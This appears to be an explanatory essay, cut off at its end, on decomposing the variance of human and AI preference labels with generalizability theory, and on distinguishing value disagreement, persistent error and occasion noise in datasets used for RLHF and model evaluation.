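# Separating value disagreement from random error when AI judges replace human judges

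## Background: preference labels and the parts of their variance

A preference label is a judge's recorded verdict on the output of an AI system. The judge either picks the better of two responses to the same prompt or scores a single response. Developers use these labels to train language models and to rank finished models. The judge used to be a person but is increasingly an AI, meaning a language model with a given prompt and settings.

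In an invented example, a user writes that her 84-year-old father has a terminal illness and doesn't know it. Her sister wants to keep it from him, and the user asks what she should do. Response A advises her to tell him and suggests some wording. Response B gives reasons on both sides and suggests first finding out how much he wants to know. Of five people who label the pair, three choose A and two choose B. An AI judge chooses A on all 21 calls. Did replacing the people with the AI judge remove value disagreement, random error, or both?

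The five labels aren't enough to settle that. If the three-to-two split also holds in the population the five labelers came from, and we code A as 1 and B as 0, the variance of the human labels on this item is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the variance of the AI judge's labels is zero. The human variance could come from a population of waverers, in which everyone finds the two responses close and each person picks A 60% of the time. It could also come from a population of two camps, in which 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B, perhaps because they think a family may decide such things together.

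Asking each person once doesn't distinguish the two populations. Asking twice does, because a waverer repeats the first answer with probability 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²), while a member of a camp always repeats it. If the people are waverers, the AI judge removed random error, which is no loss, but if they are in camps, it replaced their divided views with the majority's.

Occasion noise is variation in one judge's labels of the same item from one occasion to the next. Persistent disagreement is the difference between judges that remains when each labels the item again. Value disagreement is the part of persistent disagreement that comes from differences in what people care about. Persistent disagreement can also come from error, as when someone picks B every time because they consistently misread A.

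### What the labels are for, and how AI judges came to supply them

In training, developers use preference labels mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer collects labels on many pairs of responses and fits a reward model, which scores new responses in line with those labels. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score higher. Evaluators also use preference labels to rank language models. They compare responses from two models, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer its response.

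AI labels are replacing human labels mainly because human labels are expensive. Bai and colleagues first tried this in 2022, training a reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) then compared the two kinds of label at Google. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to an untreated baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for the model trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When evaluators compared the two models directly, neither had a significant advantage on either task. On harmlessness, 88% of the AI-labelled model's responses were rated harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

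That is a good case for AI judges if a developer only wants the average verdict, but it shows little about variance. A win rate of 50% can mean that all evaluators are indifferent between two models or that half firmly prefer each one. The comparison of AI labels with human ones also leaves out information about variance. For summarization, Lee and colleagues kept only examples on which the human annotator had expressed high confidence, which excluded the pairs that people found close.

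Lee and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to answering "1" and "2" as a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4. This label is one model's distribution over two possible answers, and nothing in the procedure makes it a forecast that 60% of people would choose the first response. Whether it matches the division among people is an empirical question.

### Generalizability theory

Educational testers have long dealt with a version of this problem, since two examiners often give the same essay different marks. Classical test theory writes an observed score as a true score plus a single error term, which combines everything that makes those marks differ. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), in *Theory of Generalizability*, instead treated a score as one observation from a universe of observations that the investigator would have accepted just as readily, such as marks from another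 examiner or on another day. Reliability then means how well one can generalize from that observation to the universe. The approach is now standard, and the handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) treats it as one of three prominent theories of measurement.

Robert Brennan, who wrote an extended treatment of generalizability theory in 2001, has for decades used one example to explain most of its terms. An investigator called Smith wants to measure how well people write. The people are her object of measurement, which means the scores should tell them apart. Essay prompts and raters are facets, and Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, defines a facet as "a set of similar conditions of measurement". Smith decides who counts as an acceptable rater. If she admits only college instructors with doctorates in English, her results may be of little interest to someone who wants to know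 how high school teachers would mark. Anyone who collects preference labels faces the same decision, and it matters more there because "human judges" might mean trained contractors in one country or everyone who uses the product.

In a crossed design, every rater marks every essay. In a nested design, each essay has its own raters. Nested designs are cheaper and closer to how crowdsourced labelling usually works, but they mix sources of variation that a crossed design would separate.

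Smith first runs a G study, which estimates how much variance each source contributes. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) gives figures for her study. Differences between people account for 0.25, the interaction of people with prompts (some people do well on one prompt and badly on another) for 0.15, and the interaction of people with raters for 0.04. A residual of 0.12 covers the three-way interaction and everything unexplained. She then runs a D study, which is a calculation and needs no new data. If each person writes on three prompts and two raters mark every essay, the first interaction shrinks to 0.15/3, the second to 0.04/2 and the residual to 0.12/6. These sum to an error variance of 0.09. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in the averaged scores that comes from differences between people, which here is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09),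 or 0.74.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI judges. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) analyzed human and AI raters together on an Advanced Placement exam in Chinese, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) crossed AI judges with essays and repeated scorings. Both studied writing assessment, where a scoring guide defines better and worse, but preference labels often have no such guide.

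### Items, judges and occasions

For preference labels the natural starting point is a design with items (i), judges (j) and occasions (o), in which every judge labels every item on every occasion. The label is then a grand mean plus seven effects:

$$X_{ijo} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_j + \nu_o + \nu_{ij} + \nu_{io} + \nu_{jo} + \nu_{ijo,e}$$

The effects are uncorrelated, so the total variance is the sum of seven variance components:

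$$\sigma^2(X) = \sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_j + \sigma^2_o + \sigma^2_{ij} + \sigma^2_{io} + \sigma^2_{jo} + \sigma^2_{ijo,e}$$

| Component | What it holds when the labels are preferences |
|---|---|
| Items, σ²ᵢ | The average verdict differs from item to item: nearly everyone picks A on one pair and nearly everyone picks B on another |
| Judges, σ²ⱼ | Some judges give higher ratings than others on everything, or pick the response shown first more often |
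| Occasions, σ²ₒ | All labels shift together between sessions, for example after a change in the instructions |
| Item by judge, σ²ᵢⱼ | Particular judges consistently favour particular responses, like a camp that picks B whenever it sees the question about the father |
| Item by occasion, σ²ᵢₒ | Everyone's view of one item moves between sessions, say because a news story has made one answer look wrong |
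| Judge by occasion, σ²ⱼₒ | One judge drifts across all items, for instance by getting more lenient when tired |
| Residual, σ²ᵢⱼₒ,ₑ | One judge changes one verdict for no reason that the design captures |

For ratings, the judge component measures severity, as it does for examiners. For choices between two responses, it depends on what "A" means. If A is always the response in first position, the component reflects differences in the judges' position bias. Lee and colleagues found this bias in their AI judges, especially the smaller ones, and countered it by running each pair in both orders and averaging the results. If the developer assigns the letters at random, no judge should favor A more than another does overall, so the component should be close to zero. Most of the interesting disagreement in pairwise labels is therefore in the item-by-judge interaction.

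Occasions often don't correspond across judges, whether they are two people's Tuesday sessions or the third calls to two different AI models. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, therefore nests repeated calls within each combination of the other facets. When the only other facets are items and judges, the variance has four components: items, judges, their interaction, and a residual. The interaction holds persistent disagreement about particular items, and the residual is occasion noise, which includes everything that changes from call to call. This simpler version is enough for most of what follows.

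The twenty identical calls show only that the AI judge's occasion noise on that item is near zero. The disagreement between people disappeared because one judge replaced five, and a single very consistent person would have had the same effect. With only one judge, the item component also merges with the item-by-judge interaction, so when labels differ between items, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the responses and how much from that judge's own leanings.

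Kishore's worked example shows how misleading repeatability can be. Its numbers are simulated, so they illustrate the logic rather than describe real models. Repeated runs of one prompt and one model agreed almost perfectly, with Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement) between .91 and .94. When the universe included other acceptable prompts and models, the generalizability coefficient of a single score was .74. The largest source of error was the interaction between responses and models.

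### When disagreement is error and when it is signal

Whether the item-by-judge interaction is a nuisance depends on what the developer chooses as the object of measurement, not on the data.

Suppose the object is the quality of the item: how good A is compared with B, on average, for the population of judges. Then a judge's particular leanings get in the way of the estimate. The interaction counts as error, and averaging over more judges shrinks it. With *n* judges who each label every item once, the generalizability coefficient in the four-component model is

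$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + (\sigma^2_{ij} + \sigma^2_{e})/n}$$

where σ²ₑ is occasion noise. This is how AI evaluation mostly proceeds. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* sets up the decomposition for models, test items and raters, and assigns disagreement among raters to error. In its simulation of a leaderboard, rater disagreement is "the dominant fixable source" of instability. For ranking models on one scale that is a sensible choice, but it is still a choice.

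Suppose instead that the goal is to measure the range of preferences in the population. A developer might want to know whether one default answer to the question about the father can serve everyone, or whether the model should ask something first. The interaction is then the quantity of interest, and only occasion noise is error. Averaging over judges would remove the interaction.

The theory has allowed for this reversal since the 1970s. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe a "principle of symmetry" due to Jean Cardinet and colleagues, under which any facet of a design can become the object of study. Psychologists had nearly always measured differences between individuals. Cardinet's group pointed out that anyone comparing the difficulty of test questions, or the attainment of educational objectives, has to treat those individual differences as error. With preference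 labels, the usual object of study is the items, but under the principle of symmetry it can also be the people who label them.

Making judges the object of measurement, with items as a random facet, still treats the interaction between them as error, because the universe score is each judge's average over all items. Two people can have identical averages and want opposite things, one preferring blunt answers about medicine and cautious ones about law, the other the reverse. To keep that difference, the object has to be the combination of judge and item, meaning what this person prefers on this question. Cardinet's framework permits combinations of facets as objects, and with this one the interaction counts as part of the universe score.

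Two invented datasets show how the choice of what to measure affects the result. In the first, the variance components are 0.10 for items, 0.08 for the item-by-judge interaction and 0.07 for occasion noise. In the second, they are 0.10, zero and 0.15. With five judges per item, the coefficient for item quality is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.15/5) = 0.77 in both, so a developer who computes only that coefficient will think the datasets equally good and equally replaceable. But the datasets differ in how much of the disagreement between judges is persistent. In the first, 0.08/(0.08 + 0.07), or 53%, of the variance between people's single labels on an item is persistent, and the share rises to 82% for averages over four labels per person. In the second, the share is zero regardless of how many labels each person gives. Adding judges improves the estimate of item quality, but a more precise estimate of an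 individual's preference requires repeated labels from that person.

Generalizability theorists call a milder form of this move fixing a facet. If Smith cares only about the three essay prompts she used, the variance from the interaction of people with prompts counts as part of the universe-score variance instead of as error. Her coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 without any new essays. In Kishore's simulation, fixing the three AI models raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98. Kishore accepts the higher number only for claims about how this panel of models judges, not about how any capable model would judge. A developer who adopts one AI judge and reports its reliability has fixed the judge facet at a single level, usually without saying so.

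### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Many readers will know a similar decomposition from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021), which reached a far wider audience than anything in educational measurement. They split the variability among judges of the same case into parts. Level noise is a difference in average severity. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article on radiation oncology, gives the example of one oncologist who consistently draws larger target volumes than another. Pattern noise is what remains when judges respond differently to particular cases, and a scoping review of medical decisions, *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, glosses it as "Judge x case interaction". Pattern noise has a stable part and an occasion part. The parts add as squares, since the book measures noise in standard deviations:

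$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2$$

These are the judge component, the item-by-judge interaction and the residual of the four-component model. The arithmetic is the same, but the book also treats all three as unwanted. Its opening, published separately as *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, explains why with the example of teams of friends firing at a target in a shooting arcade, where "in an ideal world, every shot would hit the bull's-eye". If there is one bull's-eye, any scatter around it is a fault, whether or not the same marksman always misses to the left.

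For many judgments, that premise is hard to argue with. Two defendants with the same record who committed the same crime should not get different sentences because they drew different judges. Performance ratings are another example. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a rating reflects the employee's actual performance and the rest is noise, including each rater's idiosyncratic response to the person. Researchers have also applied the premise to labels for AI. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* measured level and pattern noise in two sets of human labels and found enough to change the estimated performance of people and of ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins. Such benchmarks need an answer key, so treating disagreement as noise is reasonable, at least for questions that have one right answer.

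Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) point out that judgment analysis, an older tradition in psychology, splits a judge's verdicts into a systematic part, which depends on the features of the case, and an unsystematic residual. They equate the systematic part with what Kahneman and colleagues call stable pattern noise. Judgment analysts use that part to measure how consistently a judge uses the evidence.

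*Noise* makes an exception for matters of taste, such as film reviews, where variety among critics is welcome. The dispute over preference labels is partly about whether they belong under this exception, and some do while others don't. If response A gets a drug dose wrong and response B gets it right, a judge who reliably prefers A is reliably mistaken. But there may be no single right answer on whether to tell a dying man his diagnosis. Preference datasets often contain both kinds of item, so a single figure for the item-by-judge interaction combines stable mistakes with differences in values.

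## Why human judges disagree, and which disagreement to keep

A developer can't learn what people disagree about from an estimate of persistent disagreement, even a precise one. To find out, someone has to read the responses, ask the judges for their reasons or go back to the judges later. Researchers have tried all three, mostly in separate studies and often on small samples.

### What people disagree about

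In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read responses from two datasets of human preferences. In MultiPref, four people compare the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and say whether the better one is slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rate each response in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the difference between a person's two ratings serves as the preference. Zhang and colleagues called a pair divergent when judges preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent, or about 31% of the two datasets together. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, at least one judge significantly preferred one response and at least one other significantly preferred the alternative.

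They then read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset and sorted the likely causes into ten categories.

| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt is underspecified, and each response answers a different valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
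| Style | Complexity, or how much the response assumes the reader knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites the result as showing that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of cases.

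The analysis doesn't support a claim that strong. The last row of the table counts flawed responses, where some judges missed the flaw or cared less about it. It doesn't count the judges' own slips, such as misreading the prompt or clicking the wrong button. Those slips can't be seen in the text of the responses, and since two responses nearly always differ in length or layout, a researcher looking for a reason for the disagreement will usually find one. Three of the researchers independently sorted 50 further pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). So the table is good evidence of what people could reasonably have been disagreeing about, but it can't show how many of them would disagree again, because each person labelled a pair only once.

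The table also shows that little of the disagreement is moral. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. Preferring short answers reflects what a person cares about, so disagreement over length counts as value disagreement, but few people would mind if it were averaged away. Disagreements over safety and refusals are rarer, and two of those categories don't occur in HelpSteer2. How much moral disagreement a preference dataset contains probably depends a good deal on which prompts the developer included.

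Judges sometimes disagree about how much better a response must be to count as preferred. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. Among the five whose labels the researchers kept, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one answer, and when two people both picked a side they agreed well (mean kappa 0.68). These people mostly differed in how large a gap they needed to see before picking a side, and without the tie option some of those differences would have looked like opposite preferences. The researchers dropped the sixth person for agreeing less with the others than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56). Dropping an outlier makes sense if the disagreement is error, but the agreement figures don't show whether this step removed error or a point of view.

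*Who and What?* (2026) modelled labels using the features of texts and the characteristics of the people who labelled them. It concluded that much of the variation may come from individuals' reactions to certain items, more than from the texts' features or the labellers' characteristics alone. That looks like a large item-by-judge interaction, though without repeated labels some of it may be occasion noise.

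### Whether people stand by their labels

A different approach is to ask people, some time later, whether they still accept what they wrote. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a short text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Four people each labeled the same 500 items, on which earlier labelers had disagreed, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, the same four read all the explanations for each item, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if the person who gave it now rejects it.

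In one example, four people judged whether a text implies or contradicts the statement that newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5. The text says that the price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". Two people answered "neither" because the text gives no upper limit. One answered "implies", and one answered "contradiction", explaining that the text says 5 or 6 cents and not $5. In the second round, all four rejected the explanation for "implies". The person who had answered "contradiction" also rejected their own explanation, so the study counts that label as an error. Two of the other three accepted the explanation, so a majority vote among them would have kept the label.

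People stood by 89% of their own explanations and rejected the other 11%. Of the 500 items, 188 contained at least one self-identified error. Removing the labels they identified as errors raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. So error explained part of the disagreement, but a lot remained. Keeping only labels that most colleagues accepted raised agreement further, to 0.69, though some of that increase is automatic because the filter removes unpopular labels.

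There are two reasons for caution. The reviewers saw one another's explanations, so a person who rejected an old label may have changed their mind because of a better argument, which isn't quite the same as having made a mistake. Also, nobody labelled the items again from scratch, and finding an old explanation sensible is a weaker commitment than choosing the same label a second time.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these data to estimate variance components. Their framework allows each judge to have a personal truth about each item:

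$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

In their notation, *i* is the labeler, *j* is the item, μⱼ is the shared interpretation, and δᵢⱼ is one person's stable departure from it, which corresponds to the item-by-judge interaction. The framework also includes item difficulty, the labeler's general tendencies and momentary error. Chew and colleagues fitted three models, which predict whether a label differs from the consensus, whether the labeler later rejects it, and whether any given reviewer accepts it. They report that the review came two months after the labeling. Because the outcome is always right or wrong, or accepted or rejected, variance between items here means that some items have more errors than others, not that the average verdict differs, as it did for preference labels. The figures are standard deviations on the log-odds scale.

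| What the model predicts | Items | Labelers | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from the consensus label | 0.74 | 0.30 | Labelling rounds 0.22 |
| Rejection by the label's own author | 0.05 | 1.19 | |
| Acceptance by a given reviewer | 0.97 | 0.13 | Reviewers 1.08; labeler–reviewer pairs 0.48 |

Errors depend mainly on the item when they are defined as departures from consensus, but when they are defined by the labeler's own later opinion, nearly all the estimated variance is between people. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of a departure from consensus, though this result is partly circular because Chew and colleagues derived their measure of ambiguity from the pattern of labels. But when the standard was the labeler's own later opinion, ambiguous items had about a third lower odds of error, so people were, if anything, more comfortable with their labels on the items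 that divided them.

Chew and colleagues take all this as evidence that the individual standard describes the task better, but the figures support that conclusion less strongly than the paper suggests. People may differ greatly in how often they reject their own labels only because some are stricter reviewers than others, which is level noise. The third model is consistent with this explanation, since its largest component is the reviewer. The labeler–reviewer pair component, which would show people understanding some colleagues better than others, accounts for about a tenth of the variance among the four sources (0.23 of 2.35). Part of that could come from people favoring their own explanations, since 4 of the 16 pairs are people reviewing themselves. In the profile that Chew and colleagues describe as ideal for individual truth, labeler and pair variance are far above item variance, but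 here both are well below it. Any estimate of how much labelers vary is also rough, because there were only four.

Chew and colleagues warn that even clearly structured disagreement wouldn't prove that several answers are valid. Two people may agree because they learned from the same examples or share a shortcut, such as treating overlapping words as a sign that one sentence implies another. Specialists may also differ consistently from novices because only the specialists know the subject.

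A labeler's habits alone can produce a very stable pattern. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to tell which of the four VariErr labelers had produced a given label and explanation. It was right 57.3% of the time from a single label and explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50. One labeler wrote longer explanations than the rest, and another chose "neither" most often. Being able to identify the labelers this way doesn't show whether they care about different things.

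### Whether people repeat their choices

Few studies of preferences ask the same person the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten people came back after three days and judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of the pairs, or 68%.

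Very different kinds of preference could produce that number. Suppose for simplicity that nobody answered "about the same" the second time. People could then have had an 80–20 lean on every pair, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they could have had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 is also 0.68. Every label carries some information about the person in the first case, but most carry none in the second.

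The sample is also small. The 75 comparisons came from the same ten people, so they aren't independent. Even if they were, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 79%. Choices that people had first called "much better" held up in 73.9% of cases, against 58.6% for "slightly better". One would expect a difference in this direction, but with so few pairs it could be chance. The researchers responded by testing their models only on the "much better" pairs, which makes the test cleaner and leaves out the close calls, where people are most likely to be ambivalent.

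People agreed with themselves somewhat more often on other tasks. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied a rhetorical pattern in research papers. Two people marked whether they found examples of it annoying, with repeats hidden among the items. One gave the same label on 61 of 80 repeats and the other on 67. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar two responses were in meaning, in form and overall, using five-point scales. Each person rated three pairs again with the order reversed. On each scale, all 24 repeated ratings fell within one point of the original, while two different people came within one point of each other in only 78% to 84% of cases. The repeats came in the same session, as few as a dozen items later, so memory may have helped. Still, people seem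 to have differed more from one another than from themselves, even on a task that hardly involves values.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people rate responses or prompts on a 100-point scale. When the same person had rated two very similar items, the ratings were at least 15 points apart in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical. One person had rated a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

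Ghafouri and colleagues sorted those 44 cases into four kinds. They attributed 25 to *non-attitudes*, a survey research term for answers that people give without having an opinion, and 14 to *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Four looked like confusion about the task, such as a careless reading, and one like a real but unsettled preference. Non-attitudes therefore made up 57% of the inconsistent labels, not of all preference labels, because the 44 cases were the ones with a gap of at least 15 points. The sorting also depends heavily on content. A greeting gives nobody a reason to prefer anything, so inconsistency about greetings counts as a non-attitude more or less by definition.

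Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the less consistent judges in PluriHarms raised the average harm rating by 13 points and changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent judges were more permissive on average, so their inconsistency doesn't behave like random error around a common mean. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign that the unfiltered labels are distorted. But part of the difference may be arithmetic, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, filtering for consistency partly selects for strict views on harm, and would remove value disagreement while appearing to remove noise.

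Judges also change with their circumstances. One of the two people who looked for annoying phrases labelled two batches on different days, and marked 5.6% of one group of papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), people who labelled a tweet's sentiment within a minute of each other agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.98), but kappa was 33 points lower when their labels were more than a day apart. Drifting moods and standards could explain the drop, but the long gaps came mostly in later batches, when the labelers were also under academic pressure, so the delay itself may not be the cause.

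Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, worry about states that many judges share. Labelers who work for the same contractor may all be tired, or distressed by the same violent material, and may all come to prefer, say, more comforting responses. If a fraction *f* of labels comes from people in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing a response by δ, the overall share of votes for that response rises by *f*δ. With *f* = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the share rises by 3 percentage points, and collecting more labels under the same conditions does not reduce this shift. This is still a hypothesis, because the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and similar work, and the paper offers no direct evidence that strain changes preference labels.

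If they are right, an analysis of variance components would attribute the effect to the wrong source. A state that all judges share for months makes them agree, so its effect looks like a property of the items. If only one judge is in such a state, the effect looks like persistent disagreement. Repeating the judgments after three days would not detect the state in either case.

### When persistence and values come apart

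A disagreement between judges is more likely to reflect their values if each judge gives the same answer when asked again later. People's values usually last longer than their moods, so a judge who gives the opposite answer a week later has given little reason to think the first answer expressed a conviction. But habits and gaps in knowledge can also produce consistent answers, and a judge who holds two conflicting values can give different answers at different times that both reflect those values.

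A better rule is to keep the variation in judges' labels if the judges would still disagree, or still be torn, after each had seen what the others noticed, and if the developer means to leave the matter to the judges' own views. This applies even if individual labels change from day to day. Four cases show how this rule differs from simply testing whether a disagreement persists.

Suppose that in the example of the father who doesn't know he is dying, response B is longer, and one judge picks it every time she is asked. She may want thorough answers, which would be a real if modest preference, or she may use length as a sign of effort and not read to the end. Changing the responses can distinguish the two, which repeating the question can't do. If she still picks the longer text when the extra length is the same paragraph twice, and drops the choice once someone points this out, the preference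 was a shortcut and there is no reason to keep it. Zhang and colleagues found that verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement, so this uncertainty affects a large part of the disagreement in real datasets.

**An expert who sees an error that others miss.** Four people prefer a clearly written answer about medication, and a pharmacist prefers the other one because the clear answer recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. All five would give the same labels next week, so the disagreement is persistent. But it isn't a value disagreement, because the four would presumably switch once the pharmacist explained. A majority vote would pick the wrong answer, so the pharmacist's label should be kept and the other four corrected. Discarding dissenting labels is therefore unsafe even when a dataset shows little value disagreement.

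**A person torn between two values.** Another judge thinks that the father has a right to know and also that his last months should be peaceful. On Monday she picks A and on Thursday B. In the variance components, her changes of mind go into the residual, together with misclicks and boredom. The opening example counted wavering as random error, which is right for someone who merely finds two responses close. This judge doesn't find them close. She can say what is lost either way, and she'd probably object to recording her view as a tie. Her conflict is worth preserving, even though the label from any one day isn't, and an AI judge that picks A on every call removes the conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues accept a version of this point. They say that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind, that is a weak preference, and it can be defensible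 to train on it. But a person with no opinion can produce the same record, so telling the two apart requires the judge's reasons as well as her labels.

Some disagreements reflect a **stable moral difference**. One judge believes that the decision belongs to the patient, and another that a family may make it together. They give opposite labels every time, even after a long conversation. People who object to averaging usually have this case in mind, and both tests identify it. The disagreement can still depend partly on a question of fact. If the second judge thinks that patients who learn such a diagnosis die sooner, evidence on that might change her label. The value disagreement is the part that remains when both judges accept the same facts.

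Of the studies above, VariErr comes closest to applying the rule's first question, because its reviewers saw one another's reasons before deciding whether to stand by their own. Some of their disagreement disappeared, but much remained. However, the task was to judge what sentences imply, and the proportions could be quite different for medical ethics or political advice.

Judges can also disagree persistently because the instructions are ambiguous. When asked which response is more helpful, one person may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that each person can be consistent, so repeated labels won't reveal the problem. If the developer had one meaning in mind, a clearer question would fix this. If not, the judges' readings of "helpful" may reflect what they care about, which would be worth asking about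 directly.

### One label or several

The case for consensus labels is strongest when the answer to the rule's second question is that the developer doesn't mean to leave the matter open. Suppose a developer's policy is that the model should never tell users to withhold a diagnosis from a patient. The labels then measure whether a response follows the policy, so a judge who labels by their own disagreement with it is applying the wrong standard, however sincere and stable the objection. The same goes for questions with a known answer, such as whether code runs or a dose is safe. Chew and colleagues consider a single truth defensible when errors depend mainly on the difficulty of the items, and in that case recommend spending money on clearer items and instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give similar conditions for averaging to work: people understand the criterion in the same way, their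 views are stable, and the interface doesn't distort those views. They think many labelling tasks with clear differences in quality meet these conditions.

Even then, individual labels have some use. If careful judges keep disagreeing about the same clause of a policy, the clause is probably unclear, and someone has to see the disagreement to fix it. Some policies can't work without a record of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who have a model refuse whenever any user thinks it should, or ask for clarification when a request has several readings. A developer can't apply the first policy from a majority label, because that label doesn't show whether anyone in the minority thought the model should refuse.

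Xu and colleagues make the most ambitious case for keeping variation in preference labels. They would remove errors caused by carelessness or misunderstood instructions, but they argue that the remaining variation has value in itself, because preference labels are one of the main ways the diversity of human values gets into AI systems. They accept that some situations call for a single decision, and their model for these is a court, which issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions with it. For a preference dataset, this would mean training on one label where necessary and releasing all of them.

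Even readers who don't think variation has value in itself can accept that recommendation, because they can compute a majority from individual labels but not the reverse. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement and gave only combined scores for the rest. Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreement because the people who made the datasets still had the individual labels and supported releasing them.

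Keeping every label preserves prejudice and sloppiness along with principled dissent, but developers can keep a label on record without training a model on it. A more serious problem is that the judges may not represent the public. A split among five contractors in one city is no better a guide to public opinion than their majority view is, and a developer who preserves it may gain false confidence. Xu and colleagues therefore want developers to define the population they care about and recruit from it by quota, as survey researchers do, though they concede that this costs more.

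Developers commonly clean their data by removing judges who disagree with the rest or who contradict themselves. Removing those who disagree discards the pharmacist, and removing those who contradict themselves discards people who are torn. It is safer to filter on evidence of error that doesn't depend on the opinion itself, such as a failed attention check, a misread prompt, or a label that the judge withdraws on seeing it again.

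## Collecting labels that can tell the sources apart

Most preference datasets hold one forced choice per person per item, so no later analysis can separate persistent disagreement from occasion noise. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because more widely used datasets rarely include repeat judgments of the same output by the same person. Such repeats are rare across language research. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) cite a count that found 56 papers, out of more than 80,000 in the field's main archive, that reported how consistently people labelled the same material on different occasions. Of the ten researchers they interviewed about their labelling projects, very few had measured this consistency, and one doubted that anybody ever had.

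To get the missing information, a developer has to ask some people about some items again and let them say they prefer neither response.

### What one forced choice leaves open

The 60–40 split over the father who doesn't know he is dying could come from waverers or from two camps. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, which is that many people prefer neither response and pick one only because the form requires it. They code a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and anything else as 0. Each judge then has a personal average *m* on each item, meaning the average of the answers that judge would give if asked over and over. Three quantities describe the item:

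$$\mu = \mathrm{E}[m] \qquad\qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m) \qquad\qquad \alpha = \Pr(\text{neither})$$

The average preference is μ. Persistent disagreement is τ, the variance between the judges' personal averages. The share of answers with no strict preference is α, which can include ties, refusals and judgments that the two responses can't be compared.

An even split can arise in three extreme ways:

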